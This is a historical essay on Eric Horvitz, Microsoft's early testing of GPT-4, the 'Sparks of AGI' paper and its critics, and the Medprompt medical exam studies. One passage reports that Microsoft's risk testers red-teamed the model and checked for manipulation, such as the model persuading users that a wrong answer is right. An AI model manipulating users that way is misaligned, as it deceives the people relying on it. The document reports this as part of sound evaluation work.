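# Eric Horvitz, the early tests of GPT-4 and the "Sparks of AGI" paper

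## How Horvitz came to test GPT-4 before its release

Eric Horvitz is an American physician and computer scientist, and Microsoft's first Chief Scientific Officer. In the fall of 2022 he began trying out GPT-4, a language model that the San Francisco company OpenAI was developing in secret. OpenAI released the model on March 14, 2023, and that month Horvitz and thirteen others, including Bubeck and Chandrasekaran, published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper on their experiments with an early version. He also took part in a series of studies, which continued into 2024, on how well GPT-4 and a later OpenAI model answered medical exam questions.

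Horvitz earned an M.D. and a Ph.D. at Stanford. In his 1990 dissertation, he used probability and decision theory to work out how a program should act when it lacks the time or computing power to find the best answer. His research continued to center on decisions under uncertainty, many of them medical. He had also worried publicly about where AI might lead. In February 2009, as president of the main American scientific society for AI, he brought AI scientists together at Asilomar, California, to discuss, among other things, whether people could lose control of intelligent machines.

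### What kind of program GPT-4 was

A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Given the words "the patient complained of chest", it assigns a probability to each possible continuation, with "pain" presumably near the top. The user supplies the starting text, called the prompt. To write an answer, the program adds one continuation to the text, then predicts again from the longer text. Sébastien Bubeck, who led the Machine Learning Foundations group at Microsoft Research, described the procedure this way in a 2023 episode of Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers*.

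*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023) briefly describes the two phases in which OpenAI trained GPT-4. In the first, OpenAI trained the model only to predict text, using publicly available and licensed material. In the second, it trained the model further on human feedback. In this method, people judge sample answers, and developers use those judgments to build a scoring system and then adjust the model so that its answers score higher. OpenAI wanted the model to follow instructions and to produce toxic language, stereotypes and dangerous advice less often. This report calls the second phase safety tuning, although it does as much for the model's usefulness as for its safety.

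The Microsoft researchers tested different versions of GPT-4. For the Sparks paper they used an unreleased, text-only version, called early GPT-4 here. The New York Times reported in May 2023, in an article that the Khaleej Times reprinted, that OpenAI had not yet tuned this version to avoid hate speech, misinformation and other unwanted content. For the first medical study, Nori and colleagues tested the released model and compared it with GPT-4-base, the model before safety tuning.

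At least some of the early GPT-4 that Microsoft's staff used had probably already been through some safety tuning, unlike GPT-4-base. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research and another Sparks author, recalls in Microsoft Research's *The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited* that he once asked the model, while it was still secret, to play a colleague talking with the colleague's elderly mother. It answered that this was wrong and carried risks. A program trained only to continue text would be less likely to object in that way. The model also kept changing while they used it. Lee said in March 2023 that over many months he had watched it make up facts less and less often.

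Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine with broad, human-level mental ability, not just skill at one task such as playing Go or reading X-rays. The New York Times article used a stronger definition, a machine that can do anything the human brain can do. AGI has no agreed test under either definition, and Bubeck conceded in the podcast that intelligence is very hard to define. So two people can agree on everything GPT-4 did in an experiment and still disagree about whether it came close to AGI.

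### The first demonstrations and the Aether committee

Microsoft employees saw the model early because Microsoft was paying for much of OpenAI's work. The partnership began in 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion. According to the technology journalist Kevin Okemwa, that investment gave it exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a further $10 billion, as Fortune (2023) reported, and by May 2023 the New York Times put the total at $13 billion. Horvitz and his colleagues were therefore examining a product in which their employer had a very large stake. Lee remembers being concerned, and somewhat frustrated, when he realized that the company was about to make a big bet on a technology whose claimed abilities he did not yet believe in.

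In 2022 Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, challenged OpenAI to build a model that could pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American high-school students take for college credit, without training it specifically for that test's questions. He expected this to take two or three years, but OpenAI did it in a few months. GeekWire reported that the model got 59 of the 60 multiple-choice questions right. Gates has since described the dinner at his house where OpenAI's staff demonstrated an early version of GPT-4.

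Lee's account of his own introduction to the model involves the same exam. He said on a Microsoft Research (2023) podcast that he sat next to Horvitz while Greg Brockman of OpenAI demonstrated a version code-named Davinci 3. The program answered biology questions, and Brockman then asked it to explain its choices. Lee was struck that it explained them in terms of causes and effects, which he thought should have been impossible for a language model. He asked Horvitz where the causal analysis was coming from. Horvitz shook his head and said, "I have no idea." Lee does not say when or where this happened, so it may or may not have been the dinner at Gates's house. It was the first time Lee had seen the model, but Horvitz may have seen it before.

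Horvitz gives a different account in Microsoft's *Reflections on AI and the future of human flourishing*, his introduction to a collection of essays by outside scholars. He writes that he first encountered GPT-4 in the fall of 2022 while chairing Aether, Microsoft's internal committee on AI and its effects. Aether's leadership and engineering teams received early access to look for problems the model might cause, including its wider consequences for society. They worked from AI principles that the committee had drawn up with Microsoft's leadership in 2017, and they concentrated on risks to safety, accuracy, privacy and fairness in products built on the model.

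Horvitz also says that while the broader team worked on safety and fairness, he tried the model on hard problems in medicine, education and the sciences. So the chair of the committee looking for risks spent at least part of his time finding out how much the model could do. Those explorations became the case studies he later gave to the contributors to the essay collection. His choice of medicine is unsurprising, given his training.

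Ece Kamar, a Microsoft researcher and Sparks co-author, has described the work on risks in more detail, though without linking it to Aether by name. In her April 2023 episode of Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers*, she said that she and many colleagues were involved from the first days of Microsoft's contact with GPT-4. They began by using the model and writing down what it could and could not do, then tried to work out the general risks from those instances. The risks included made-up information, offensive language, bias, and what they called manipulation, meaning that the model might try to persuade a user that a wrong answer was right.

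Kamar's colleagues checked for invented facts on a large scale by having GPT-4 simulate conversations that started from common search queries and then check them for errors. People reviewed GPT-4's assessments because it could be wrong about its own mistakes. Her colleagues also used red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, for the areas where an error would do the most harm. Kamar gave the example of a wrong answer to an urgent health question.

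### Peter Lee's group and the new Bing

The researchers who ran most of the Sparks experiments came in through Lee, not Aether. In a conversation with Gates and Bubeck that Microsoft Research published in 2025, Lee said that he was first "pulled into the tent", as Microsoft's staff put it, and could then choose a few people from Microsoft Research to investigate the model seriously. He chose Bubeck first.

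Bubeck's enthusiasm was unexpected, because he had spent about a year trying to prove mathematically that models of this type could never reason. He brought a problem they could not solve to a meeting with Lee and Gates. Gates suggested trying it on the new model that OpenAI had just shown him, and the model solved it immediately.

In *First Contact*, the opening chapter of a book on GPT-4 in medicine, Lee writes that his assignment came from both companies and that he had daily access to the model for more than six months before its public release. GPT-4 was released on March 14, 2023, so his access began no later than mid-September 2022, which roughly matches Horvitz's "fall of 2022".

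BigDATAwire's *Has GPT-4 Ignited the Fuse of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023), a trade-press report, gives a slightly different origin for the paper, tracing it to observations that Bubeck's Machine Learning Foundations team made while working to build GPT-4 into Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Microsoft Research did do such work. Kamar used Bing as an example, explaining that the model gave more accurate answers when engineers placed the top search results in its prompt. But neither Lee nor Bubeck, who were both directly involved, mentions Bing in explaining how Bubeck joined. Most likely, Lee's invitation gave the team access to the model, and the team then spent some of its time with it on Bing. In either case, the Sparks group gained access separately from the committee that Horvitz chaired.

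The two routes overlapped. Lee and Horvitz watched a demonstration together, and Kamar both worked on the risks and co-wrote the Sparks paper. Others at Microsoft also had access. According to Microsoft's *AI Explainer*, the researcher Ahmed Awadallah was part of a group from across the company that spent several months evaluating the model in partnership with OpenAI.

The main dates run as follows.

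| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2022 | OpenAI finishes training GPT-4. |
| Fall 2022 | Horvitz, the Aether teams and Lee's researchers work with the model in secret. |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, which runs on the older GPT-3.5. Horvitz gives a public lecture on AI at the University of Michigan. |
| January 2023 | Microsoft announces its $10 billion investment in OpenAI. |
| February 7, 2023 | Microsoft shows the new Bing to nearly 100 journalists and analysts, Fortune among them. |
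| March 14, 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4. Microsoft confirms to the public that Bing has been using an early version for five weeks, as GeekWire reports. |
| March 2023 | The Sparks paper and the first medical study appear. |
| May 2023 | The New York Times reports on the dispute over the Sparks paper. Late in the month Microsoft begins publishing Horvitz's essay collection, the AI Anthology. |

### Who did what

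The Sparks paper lists its fourteen authors alphabetically, from Bubeck to Zhang, so Horvitz's fifth place doesn't indicate his share of the work. The New York Times called Bubeck the lead author, and Microsoft presented the paper as the work of Bubeck and his collaborators. Bubeck's own recollections are also consistent with this. He recalls trying the model on a drawing task in the middle of the night, and Lee giving it a poem to analyze.

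Horvitz's part is much less clear. He lists the paper among his works on Microsoft Research's *Eric Horvitz* page, next to his case studies in education, medicine and the sciences. Yet he does not mention it in his account of that fall, and neither the author list nor the New York Times article links him to any particular experiment. Some of his case studies may have been included in the paper, or he may equally have contributed mainly as a senior adviser. There is no good reason to call Sparks "Horvitz's paper" or to assume he was listed as an author only as a courtesy.

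His role in the medical research is clearer. The first study lists its five authors out of alphabetical order, with Harsha Nori of Microsoft first and Horvitz last. Many scientific fields reserve the last place for the senior researcher who guided the project. Horvitz is also last on the follow-up papers of November 2023 and 2024. Another author of the first study, Scott Mayer McKinney, worked at OpenAI, so the company that made the model also helped evaluate it.

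Lee had meanwhile been running his own medical tests. He gave the model the first two steps of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which doctors must pass to practice in the country, and described the results in a private report of about 200 pages. He sent copies to Gates and Bubeck, and much of the material went into his book. His tests were separate from the published study by Nori and colleagues. Only Nori and Horvitz co-wrote both that study and the Sparks paper.

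## The "Sparks" paper: its tests, its claim and the objections

The Sparks paper is about 155 pages long, and a good part of it is GPT-4 output. The account below relies on the authors' public statements, press reports and critics who quoted the paper.

The central claim of "Sparks of AGI" was that early GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quoted those words a day after the paper appeared, in a post attacking it. The Decoder, a technology news site, quoted the paper's limits on this claim. The paper said it did not mean that GPT-4 was perfect at what it did, came close to doing everything a person can do, or had goals of its own. It also called GPT-4's patterns of intelligence "decidedly not human-like".

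Given those limits, the main message of "Sparks" seems to be that GPT-4 showed more general intelligence than older models, as The Decoder observed. Even Marcus partly agreed, writing in Communications of the ACM the same month that GPT-4 was clearly better than GPT-3.5, though only in degree.

Bubeck said on the Microsoft Research podcast that GPT-4 remembered nothing from one session to the next and that users could not teach it anything lasting. He thought it would qualify as AGI in the full sense if it could remember and learn in these ways.

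### Why the researchers invented their own tasks

AI researchers usually compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Bubeck thought these no longer worked for GPT-4. OpenAI had not disclosed the model's training data, which might have included the questions. This problem, called contamination, can inflate a model's score. Bubeck's example was BIG-bench, a public set of tests from Google. Its creators had hidden a code in the files so that people could tell whether a model had been trained on them, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code. He also considered the usual benchmarks too easy.

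Exams written for people had a different flaw. GPT-4 outscored every human user of a website that offers mock Amazon programming interviews, but Bubeck thought it misleading to conclude that Amazon could hire it. Interviewers assume that a candidate will remember one day's work the next, which GPT-4 would not do.

Horvitz and his colleagues made up tasks that they did not expect to find online, gave them to GPT-4 and judged the answers themselves. They chose tasks to cover the abilities in a 1994 definition of intelligence: reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, grasping complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience.

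The definition comes from an editorial that 52 signatories published in the Wall Street Journal during the dispute over *The Bell Curve*, a book about intelligence and race. The editorial also defended IQ tests against the charge of bias against Black Americans. The linguist Emily M. Bender and the researcher Alex Hanna went through this history in *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella* (2023), an episode of their podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, and objected to the use of the editorial in "Sparks". Their complaint about the choice of authority is fair, but it matters less for the experiments, since the same list of abilities could have come from many other places.

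### The main tests

One of the first tasks was to prove in rhyme that there are infinitely many prime numbers, according to the New York Times article in the Khaleej Times. The standard proof is more than two thousand years old. If you multiply together all the primes on any finite list and add one, none of them divides the result, so the list must be missing at least one prime. GPT-4's poem impressed Bubeck so much that he found it hard to understand what he was chatting with. An early online reviewer of the paper was not impressed, reasoning that the proof must occur many times in the training data and that GPT-4 only had to put it into verse.

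The stacking puzzle is harder to explain that way. The researchers asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail so that the pile would be stable. In *Greetings, People Of Earth*, a 2023 episode of the radio show This American Life, Bubeck compared two answers. ChatGPT, running on the older model, suggested balancing the nail on the bottle and then putting the eggs on the nail. GPT-4 put the book at the bottom and arranged the eggs on it in a three-by-three square to spread the weight. It then put the laptop on the eggs, the bottle on the laptop and the nail on the bottle cap. Bubeck called this "absolutely the right answer". The puzzle has no answer key, though, and he based his verdict on the plan seeming sensible to him.

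In the best-known example, Bubeck asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams in mathematical documents. The code it wrote produced a crude but recognizable animal with an oval body, rectangular legs and a small yellow triangle for a horn. This surprised him because early GPT-4 had been trained only on text. He was fairly sure nobody had put a TikZ unicorn online, and he said further experiments confirmed that GPT-4 had drawn it by itself.

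Kamar suspected that the model had memorized a drawing. To check, the researchers deleted the lines of code that drew the horn and turned the unicorn to face the other way. They then gave the code to a fresh session of GPT-4 and asked it to add a horn, which it put on the head. This is better evidence than the original picture, because even a model that had memorized a unicorn would have had to work out from the altered code where the head was.

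The team also tested whether GPT-4 could use tools. They described commands in the prompt, such as ones for searching the web and doing a calculation, and GPT-4 used them to solve problems. Bubeck said this worked even with commands he had just invented. The online reviewer thought the prompts were leading, since telling a model that it may use a command makes that command a likely continuation of the text.

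The test Lee found most unsettling was one of theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people know and believe. In Lee's scenario, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves, and then both come back. Lee asked what everyone would think. GPT-4 answered correctly that John would expect the cat in the basket and Mark would expect it in the box. It added that the cat would think it was in the box, and that the box and the basket would think nothing because they were not sentient. Bubeck went further than Lee, saying he could not distinguish GPT-4's theory of mind from an adult's.

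### What GPT-4 got wrong

"Sparks of AGI" also reports failures. When given odd versions of familiar commands, such as one that joins pieces of text in reverse order, GPT-4 used them as if they were the ordinary ones.

Other failures involved planning. The researchers asked GPT-4 for a poem whose last line repeated the words of the first in reverse order and still made sense, which requires choosing the first line with the last in mind. "I heard his voice across the crowd", for example, becomes the meaningless "crowd the across voice his heard I". GPT-4 failed, and the researchers blamed the way it produces text one piece at a time, with no chance to look ahead or revise. The online reviewer suspected a simpler cause, that the model had not properly understood "reverse".

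In Bubeck's favorite example, GPT-4 had to change one digit in 3 × 7 + 21 × 27, which equals 588, so that the total changed by a given amount. A person would try several changes before answering. According to Bubeck, GPT-4 picked a digit more or less at random. A wrong choice then became part of the text it was continuing, and it went on to justify the mistake.

GPT-4 did much better at ordinary arithmetic when it wrote out its work. For problems such as 116 × 114 + 178 × 157, the researchers asked it to think step by step and write down every intermediate result before the answer. Accuracy rose to 100% for numbers from 1 to 40 and 90% for numbers from 1 to 200. These written steps, called a chain of thought, help because the model can use each result it has written down and doesn't have to produce the whole answer at once.

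### Grading a proof by hand

Unlike arithmetic, many of the other tasks had no answers that anyone could check. One of the paper's mathematical proofs shows how much the results depended on the person grading.

The proof concerned a function *g* and two numbers for which g(x) + g(y) ≤ 2xy. One step had to rule out that both g(x) > x² and g(y) ≥ y². GPT-4 wrote that this would contradict the assumption, but did not show why. A reader in an online discussion called the step "complete nonsense" and the proof wrong.

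Another reader then filled in the gap. A square is never negative, so (x − y)² ≥ 0, which rearranges to x² + y² ≥ 2xy. If g(x) > x² and g(y) ≥ y², it follows that

g(x) + g(y) > x² + y² ≥ 2xy,

which does contradict the assumption. The first reader withdrew the charge and called the proof incomplete instead.

A grader might assume that a human writer knew the missing step and left it out as obvious, but the test of GPT-4 was meant to find out whether there was any reasoning behind its text. The reader still suspected that the model had produced the contradiction it needed without working out why it held. The reader suggested a better test, which would give each problem in two versions, one true and one made false by a small change, and ask for a proof or a counterexample.

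### Objections to the paper

The most practical objection was that outsiders could not check the results. OpenAI never released the early version, and Microsoft said that the public one was less powerful. Many people tried the same prompts on the released GPT-4, but if it failed, the authors could say that theirs had been better. These attempts could therefore support the paper's claim more easily than refute it.

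Marcus was more troubled by the secrecy about training. Without access to the data, he argued, scientists could not tell whether GPT-4 had reasoned its way to an answer or had seen something similar before. He added that OpenAI had begun to train on users' experiments, which would make retesting harder. "Sparks of AGI" addressed this problem by inventing new tasks, which is a fairly good answer for the altered unicorn but a weak one for the rhyming proof. Searching the web for a match cannot settle the matter either, because a model can draw on many similar examples without copying any of them.

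Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University called the paper an example of companies using the format of research for "PR pitches". He pointed out that "Sparks of AGI" admits in its introduction that its approach is subjective and informal and might not meet rigorous scientific standards. Informal exploration is a reasonable way to begin studying a new system, and a standard benchmark would probably not have included drawing a unicorn in TikZ, but a claim about general intelligence needs more support. Several researchers who had read the paper told This American Life that proving the claim would take all kinds of experiments that nobody had yet done.

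The online reviewer had a related complaint, that "Sparks" seemed to be making a case for GPT-4 as an early AGI, with examples to match. The paper does include failures, and a whole section covers the model's lack of planning. But most of the well-known examples have no success rate, so readers can't tell an answer that GPT-4 got right once in ten attempts from one it got right every time. Kamar herself told the New York Times that the behaviors were "not always consistent".

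Marcus questioned the phrase "early AGI", asking whether a calculator, Siri or Eliza, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, might also count as an early, incomplete AGI. One fair reply is that GPT-4 handled law, medicine, programming and poetry, while a calculator only calculates. But "Sparks of AGI" set no threshold for how many abilities a system needs, or at what level, so no result could have shown the claim to be false. Bender made a similar point on Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, arguing that a bar exam tries to measure knowledge a lawyer will need, and that nobody had shown that passing it means anything comparable for a language model.

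Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that everyone, including the people who work on complicated machines, tends to treat them as if they were human. She accepted that GPT-4 was powerful but doubted that anyone could infer human-like reasoning or common sense from its text. Bubeck also called this tendency a big danger, yet he said in the same interview that GPT-4 "really understands" what a unicorn is and that users develop a kind of relationship with it. Gopnik's warning applies especially to the "Sparks" experiment because the people who had these reactions also did the grading.

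Microsoft, the authors' employer, had invested in OpenAI and so had a reason to welcome the result, but some of the authors began as doubters. The mathematician Ronen Eldan had expected GPT-4 only to bluff better than ChatGPT, and changed his mind after long mathematical conversations with it. His change of mind carries some weight, but it was not an independent check. The researchers had signed secrecy agreements and could not discuss the model with anyone who lacked access, so a small group of them met every Friday to share their latest experiences.

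### Follow-up experiments

Outside researchers soon tested the public models more systematically. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) expected that because GPT-4 had mainly learned to predict internet text, it would do better when the right answer was a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood should make no difference.

One of their eleven tasks was decoding a cipher called rot-13, in which each letter moves thirteen places along the alphabet. They took 100 sentences from a news service, replaced some of the words with unlikely ones, and then shuffled the words to make very improbable sentences. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The decoding procedure is the same for both kinds of sentence, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary ones correctly and 13% of the shuffled ones. When asked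 to reverse a list of words, it scored 97% if the answer was a likely sentence and 53% if it was an unlikely one.

The authors explain this with Bayes' rule. The probability of an output given an input is proportional to

P(input | output) × P(output).

Only one output fits the input in a cipher, so the first factor should determine the output. If the model estimates that factor imperfectly, several outputs remain possible, and the second factor favors the one that sounds most ordinary. With a rarer cipher that shifts letters by twelve places, GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

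GPT-4 also did worse on less common versions of a task. It correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. When the researchers changed the numbers in the formula to 7/5 and 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

These results undermine inferring a general ability from one good answer. A person who can decode one rot-13 message can presumably decode any other, but GPT-4 often could not. The results do not refute the Sparks paper, however. McCoy and colleagues tested the public model from June 2023, mostly with simple prompts, and claimed only that some cases are harder for it than others. They also credited the Sparks paper with discussing the limits of next-word prediction.

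A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1, which OpenAI had trained to produce a chain of thought before answering. It did far better on rare tasks than earlier models had. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for first letters. But its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

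In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, the Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman (2023) similarly made small changes to theory-of-mind puzzles that GPT-3.5 had passed. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability that Sam believed it held chocolate. He argued that such failures should outweigh a good average. A program that knows 3 × 7 but fails completely on 213 × 261, for example, has probably memorized answers rather than learned to multiply.

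Ullman also tried a version of the cat puzzle that is nearly the same as Lee's. Mark had moved the cat himself, but GPT-3.5 wrongly gave a 99% probability that he would think it was in the basket. GPT-4 got this right for Lee, so Ullman's experiment cannot count against the Sparks result. The comparison suggests progress between the two models, but it does not show that the ability was robust. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, GPT-4 matched people on standard tests of false belief, but the test questions had probably been in its training data, and it did not always answer reworded versions correctly.

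Bubeck and McCoy debated in the Simons Institute's *Sparks versus embers* (2024). Bubeck, by then at OpenAI, defended the motion that current methods of scaling up language models could produce the new proof techniques needed to solve major open problems in mathematics. McCoy opposed it.

In 2023 Bubeck said that GPT-4 clearly could not make new mathematical discoveries. He imagined a successor proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with the distribution of primes, in the proof-checking language Lean and in a form that no human could understand. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that in November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, released a Lean proof of the hypothesis that was 17 million lines long. Independent mathematicians verified it with several checking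 programs, he says. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Models can now carry out the kind of long chains of reasoning that GPT-4 could not, but Claude is a different model with different training, so its success does not show how much of GPT-4's performance in 2022 came from reasoning and how much from memory.

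## The medical exam studies, from GPT-4 to o1

Exam questions have answer keys, which most of the Sparks tasks lacked. For the first medical study, in March 2023, Nori and colleagues gave GPT-4 two sets of official practice questions for the USMLE, the American medical licensing exam. They bought 2,173 self-assessment questions from the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps run the exam, and took 376 more from its sample tests. Candidates have to get about 60% right to pass.

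The authors say their questions are behind a paywall. That seems true of only 2,173 of them, because the appendix links to files on the exam's public website for the other 376.

### The plain prompt and its scores

The researchers kept the prompt as simple as they could. It began with a line announcing multiple-choice questions about medical knowledge, then gave the question and its lettered options, and ended with the word "Answer" and an opening parenthesis. This made a letter the most likely continuation, and the researchers also adjusted the model's output to favor the letters of the available options. For the five-shot version, they added five solved questions, picked at random from the same set, to this zero-shot prompt.

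With five examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 86.65% on the purchased questions and 86.70% on the sample tests. GPT-3.5 scored 53.61% and 58.78%. The paper's introduction labels GPT-4's two scores zero-shot, but its tables give the zero-shot scores as 83.76% and 84.31%. The error makes little difference, since GPT-4 was more than 20 points above the pass mark either way.

These results do not show that GPT-4 passed the USMLE. The researchers used practice questions and had no access to recent live exams or their scoring rules. Step 3, the last part of the exam, also includes 13 computer simulations in which the candidate manages a patient's care as the case develops, and the researchers did not test GPT-4 on those.

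Roughly one question in seven referred to a photograph, chart or other image, which the text-only model never received. GPT-4 still got 70% of these right in the purchased set and 80% in the sample tests, compared with 88% to 90% of questions without images.

The researchers looked into one of these cases, in which a man has had heartburn for ten years after late or spicy meals and the question refers to a photograph of his esophagus. GPT-4 correctly chose the option about the muscle at the bottom of the esophagus relaxing when it should not. When the researchers asked how it could answer without the photograph, it replied that the history pointed to acid reflux and that this kind of relaxation was the most common cause. That is reasonable, and a medical student might well have guessed the same way. But the researchers did not identify which questions could be answered without their image,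 so the 70% and 80% are hard to interpret.

### The cost of safety tuning

GPT-4-base, the model before safety tuning, beat the released model on nearly every test. The researchers put the difference at 3 to 5 points, though their tables show a wider range. On the USMLE questions, the gap was 0 to 2 points with five examples in the prompt and about 2 to 6 points with none. On MedQA, a public set of USMLE-style questions, GPT-4-base scored 86.1% with five examples and the released model scored 81.4%.

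The authors suggest that safety tuning caused the loss, which is likely, since it is the main difference between the two models. But they also gave the released model its questions as a chat, and on the USMLE questions the gap shrank once the prompt included examples. Some of the loss may therefore have come from trouble with the format rather than lost medical knowledge.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if the probability it assigns to its answers matches how often they are right. To measure this, Nori and colleagues grouped answers by the probability the model assigned to the letter it chose, then checked what share of each group was correct. In the group where GPT-4's average probability was 0.96, 93% of its answers were correct. At a similar probability, only 55% of GPT-3.5's answers were correct.

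This could matter more to a doctor than a few points of accuracy. Suppose that treating a patient for the right disease brings a benefit of 1, and treating for the wrong one does a harm of 10. If *p* is the probability that the diagnosis is right, treatment is worthwhile only when

*p* × 1 > (1 − *p*) × 10,

so *p* must be above 10/11, or about 0.91. A stated probability of 0.96 clears that bar for both models. GPT-4's real success rate of 0.93 clears it too, but with GPT-3.5 the doctor would be treating the wrong disease almost half the time.

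This method of measuring calibration only works on multiple-choice questions, where the model gives each option a probability. A doctor who asks an open-ended question gets paragraphs of advice, and the paper described measuring calibration for long answers as a still unsolved research problem.

### Had GPT-4 seen the questions before?

The researchers devised a test for contamination that needs only the model itself, not its training data. They called it MELD, for "memorization effects Levenshtein detector". It works as follows:

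1. Cut a question in half and give the model the first half.
2. Have the model continue for the length of the missing half.
3. Count how many single-character changes would turn the model's version into the true one. This count is the Levenshtein distance.
4. Divide it by the largest distance possible and subtract the result from one. A score of at least 0.95 counts as a near-exact match.

For example, if the missing half has 200 characters and the model gets eight wrong, the score is 1 − 8/200 = 0.96, which counts as a match. A match is very unlikely to happen by chance, so it is good evidence that the model has seen the text.

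GPT-4 reproduced questions from SQuAD 2.0, a well-known public set of reading questions, with 99% overlap in 17% of cases. Its overlap on the USMLE questions never reached 50%.

Finding no match proves much less, as the authors acknowledged. A model could have learned the answer without the exact wording of the question, or have seen a paraphrase of it. Similarly, a student may remember that the man from sub-Saharan Africa with blood in his urine had schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, but be unable to write out the question. Questions behind a paywall can also end up on the internet if someone who has paid for access copies them.

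GPT-4 also scored almost the same on the free sample tests as on the purchased questions. If it had memorized the sample tests, it should have done noticeably better on them. This is only weak evidence against memorization, because one set may be harder than the other.

Memorization is a greater worry with MedQA because its questions are public. In November 2023 the researchers wrote that they had found no evidence of memorization with MELD in the datasets they were then using, which included MedQA. But the March paper gives no MELD result for MedQA. The researchers conceded that concerns about contamination remained.

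### Medprompt

In March the researchers had deliberately kept their prompts simple. They briefly tried asking GPT-4 to think step by step on the sample tests, and it did no better. Eight months later, *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) examined how much GPT-4's scores could rise with better prompting. The model to beat was Med-PaLM 2, a Google model with additional training on medical questions, which had scored 86.5% on MedQA.

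Their method, Medprompt, starts with a separate set of practice questions whose answers are known. GPT-4 writes a chain of thought and an answer for each one, and the researchers throw out every question it gets wrong. Another program turns each remaining question into a long list of numbers, arranged so that questions with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between a practice question *q* and a test question *Q*, with lists *v* and *w*, is

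1 − (*v* · *w*) / (|*v*| |*w*|),

which is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge.

For each test question, Medprompt finds the five most similar practice questions and puts them in the prompt, along with GPT-4's own reasoning for each. It then runs the test question five times, shuffling the answer choices each time, and takes the most common answer. The choices are shuffled because GPT-4 tended slightly to favor certain positions in the list.

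With Medprompt, GPT-4 scored 90.2% on MedQA, up from 81.4% with five random examples in March. It got 9.8% of the questions wrong, compared with 13.5% for Med-PaLM 2, a 27% cut in errors, as the Medprompt paper reports. On MedQA's US test of 1,273 questions, GPT-4 answered about 47 more questions correctly than Med-PaLM 2.

In *Microsoft's The Power of Prompting*, a blog post about the study, Horvitz shows how the score rose as the researchers added each part.

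| Prompt | MedQA score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 81.7% | |
| Five random examples | 83.9% | 2.2 |
| The same, with chains of thought | 87.3% | 3.4 |
| Similar examples instead of random ones | 88.4% | 1.1 |
| Vote over shuffled choices | 90.2% | 1.8 |

The paper's text puts the last gain at 2.2 points, which doesn't fit these scores. The authors warn that the parts interact, so adding them in a different order would give different gains. Chains of thought clearly helped here, although the simpler version in March had not. GPT-4 scored 86.9% with its own chains and 83.8% with chains that clinicians had written for Med-PaLM 2, both with five fixed examples and no vote.

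The scores in the first two rows of the table are 2.8 and 2.5 points higher than in March, when GPT-4 scored 78.9% with no examples and 81.4% with five. A likely reason is that the researchers used a newer model. *From Medprompt to o1*, a later paper by the same group (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024), identifies the model behind the original Medprompt results as GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023, while the 81.4% came from the first public GPT-4. So about 2.5 of the 8.8 points that the researchers gained over their March score may be due to the newer model, though small differences in the prompts or the random examples could also have played a part. The remaining 6.3 points are a fairer estimate of what Medprompt itself added to a five-shot prompt.

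GPT-4-base also complicates the comparison with Med-PaLM 2, because with five random examples it already scored 86.1%, within half a point of the specialist model. Much of the improvement that seemed to come from Medprompt may have been easier to reach before safety tuning.

Nori and colleagues set aside a random 20% of each dataset and did not look at it until they had settled on the final prompt. Across nine medical datasets, GPT-4 averaged 91.3% on these hidden questions and 90.6% on the rest. The similar scores are good evidence that the researchers had not tuned Medprompt to particular questions. But comparing them can't detect contamination, because if OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on MedQA, the model would have had the same advantage on both parts.

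Medprompt also worked outside medicine. On eight other sets of exam questions, in fields including law, accounting, philosophy and nursing, it beat a zero-shot prompt by an average of 7.3 points, about the same as its 7.1-point gain in medicine.

### o1-preview

By 2024 OpenAI had built one part of Medprompt, the chain of thought, into its o1 models. Nori and colleagues reported that one of them, o1-preview, scored 96.0% on MedQA with a simple zero-shot prompt.

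The 96.0% score probably took more than a plain prompt. A chart in *Advances in run-time strategies for next-generation foundation models*, Microsoft's blog post on the study, shows an average of 94.9% with the plain prompt and 96.0% only when the researchers took a vote over 15 answers. The plain prompt's average is still well above Medprompt's 90.2%. MedQA may also have had little room left for improvement. Google researchers had found that a small but notable share of its questions had wrong answer keys, missing information or ambiguous wording.

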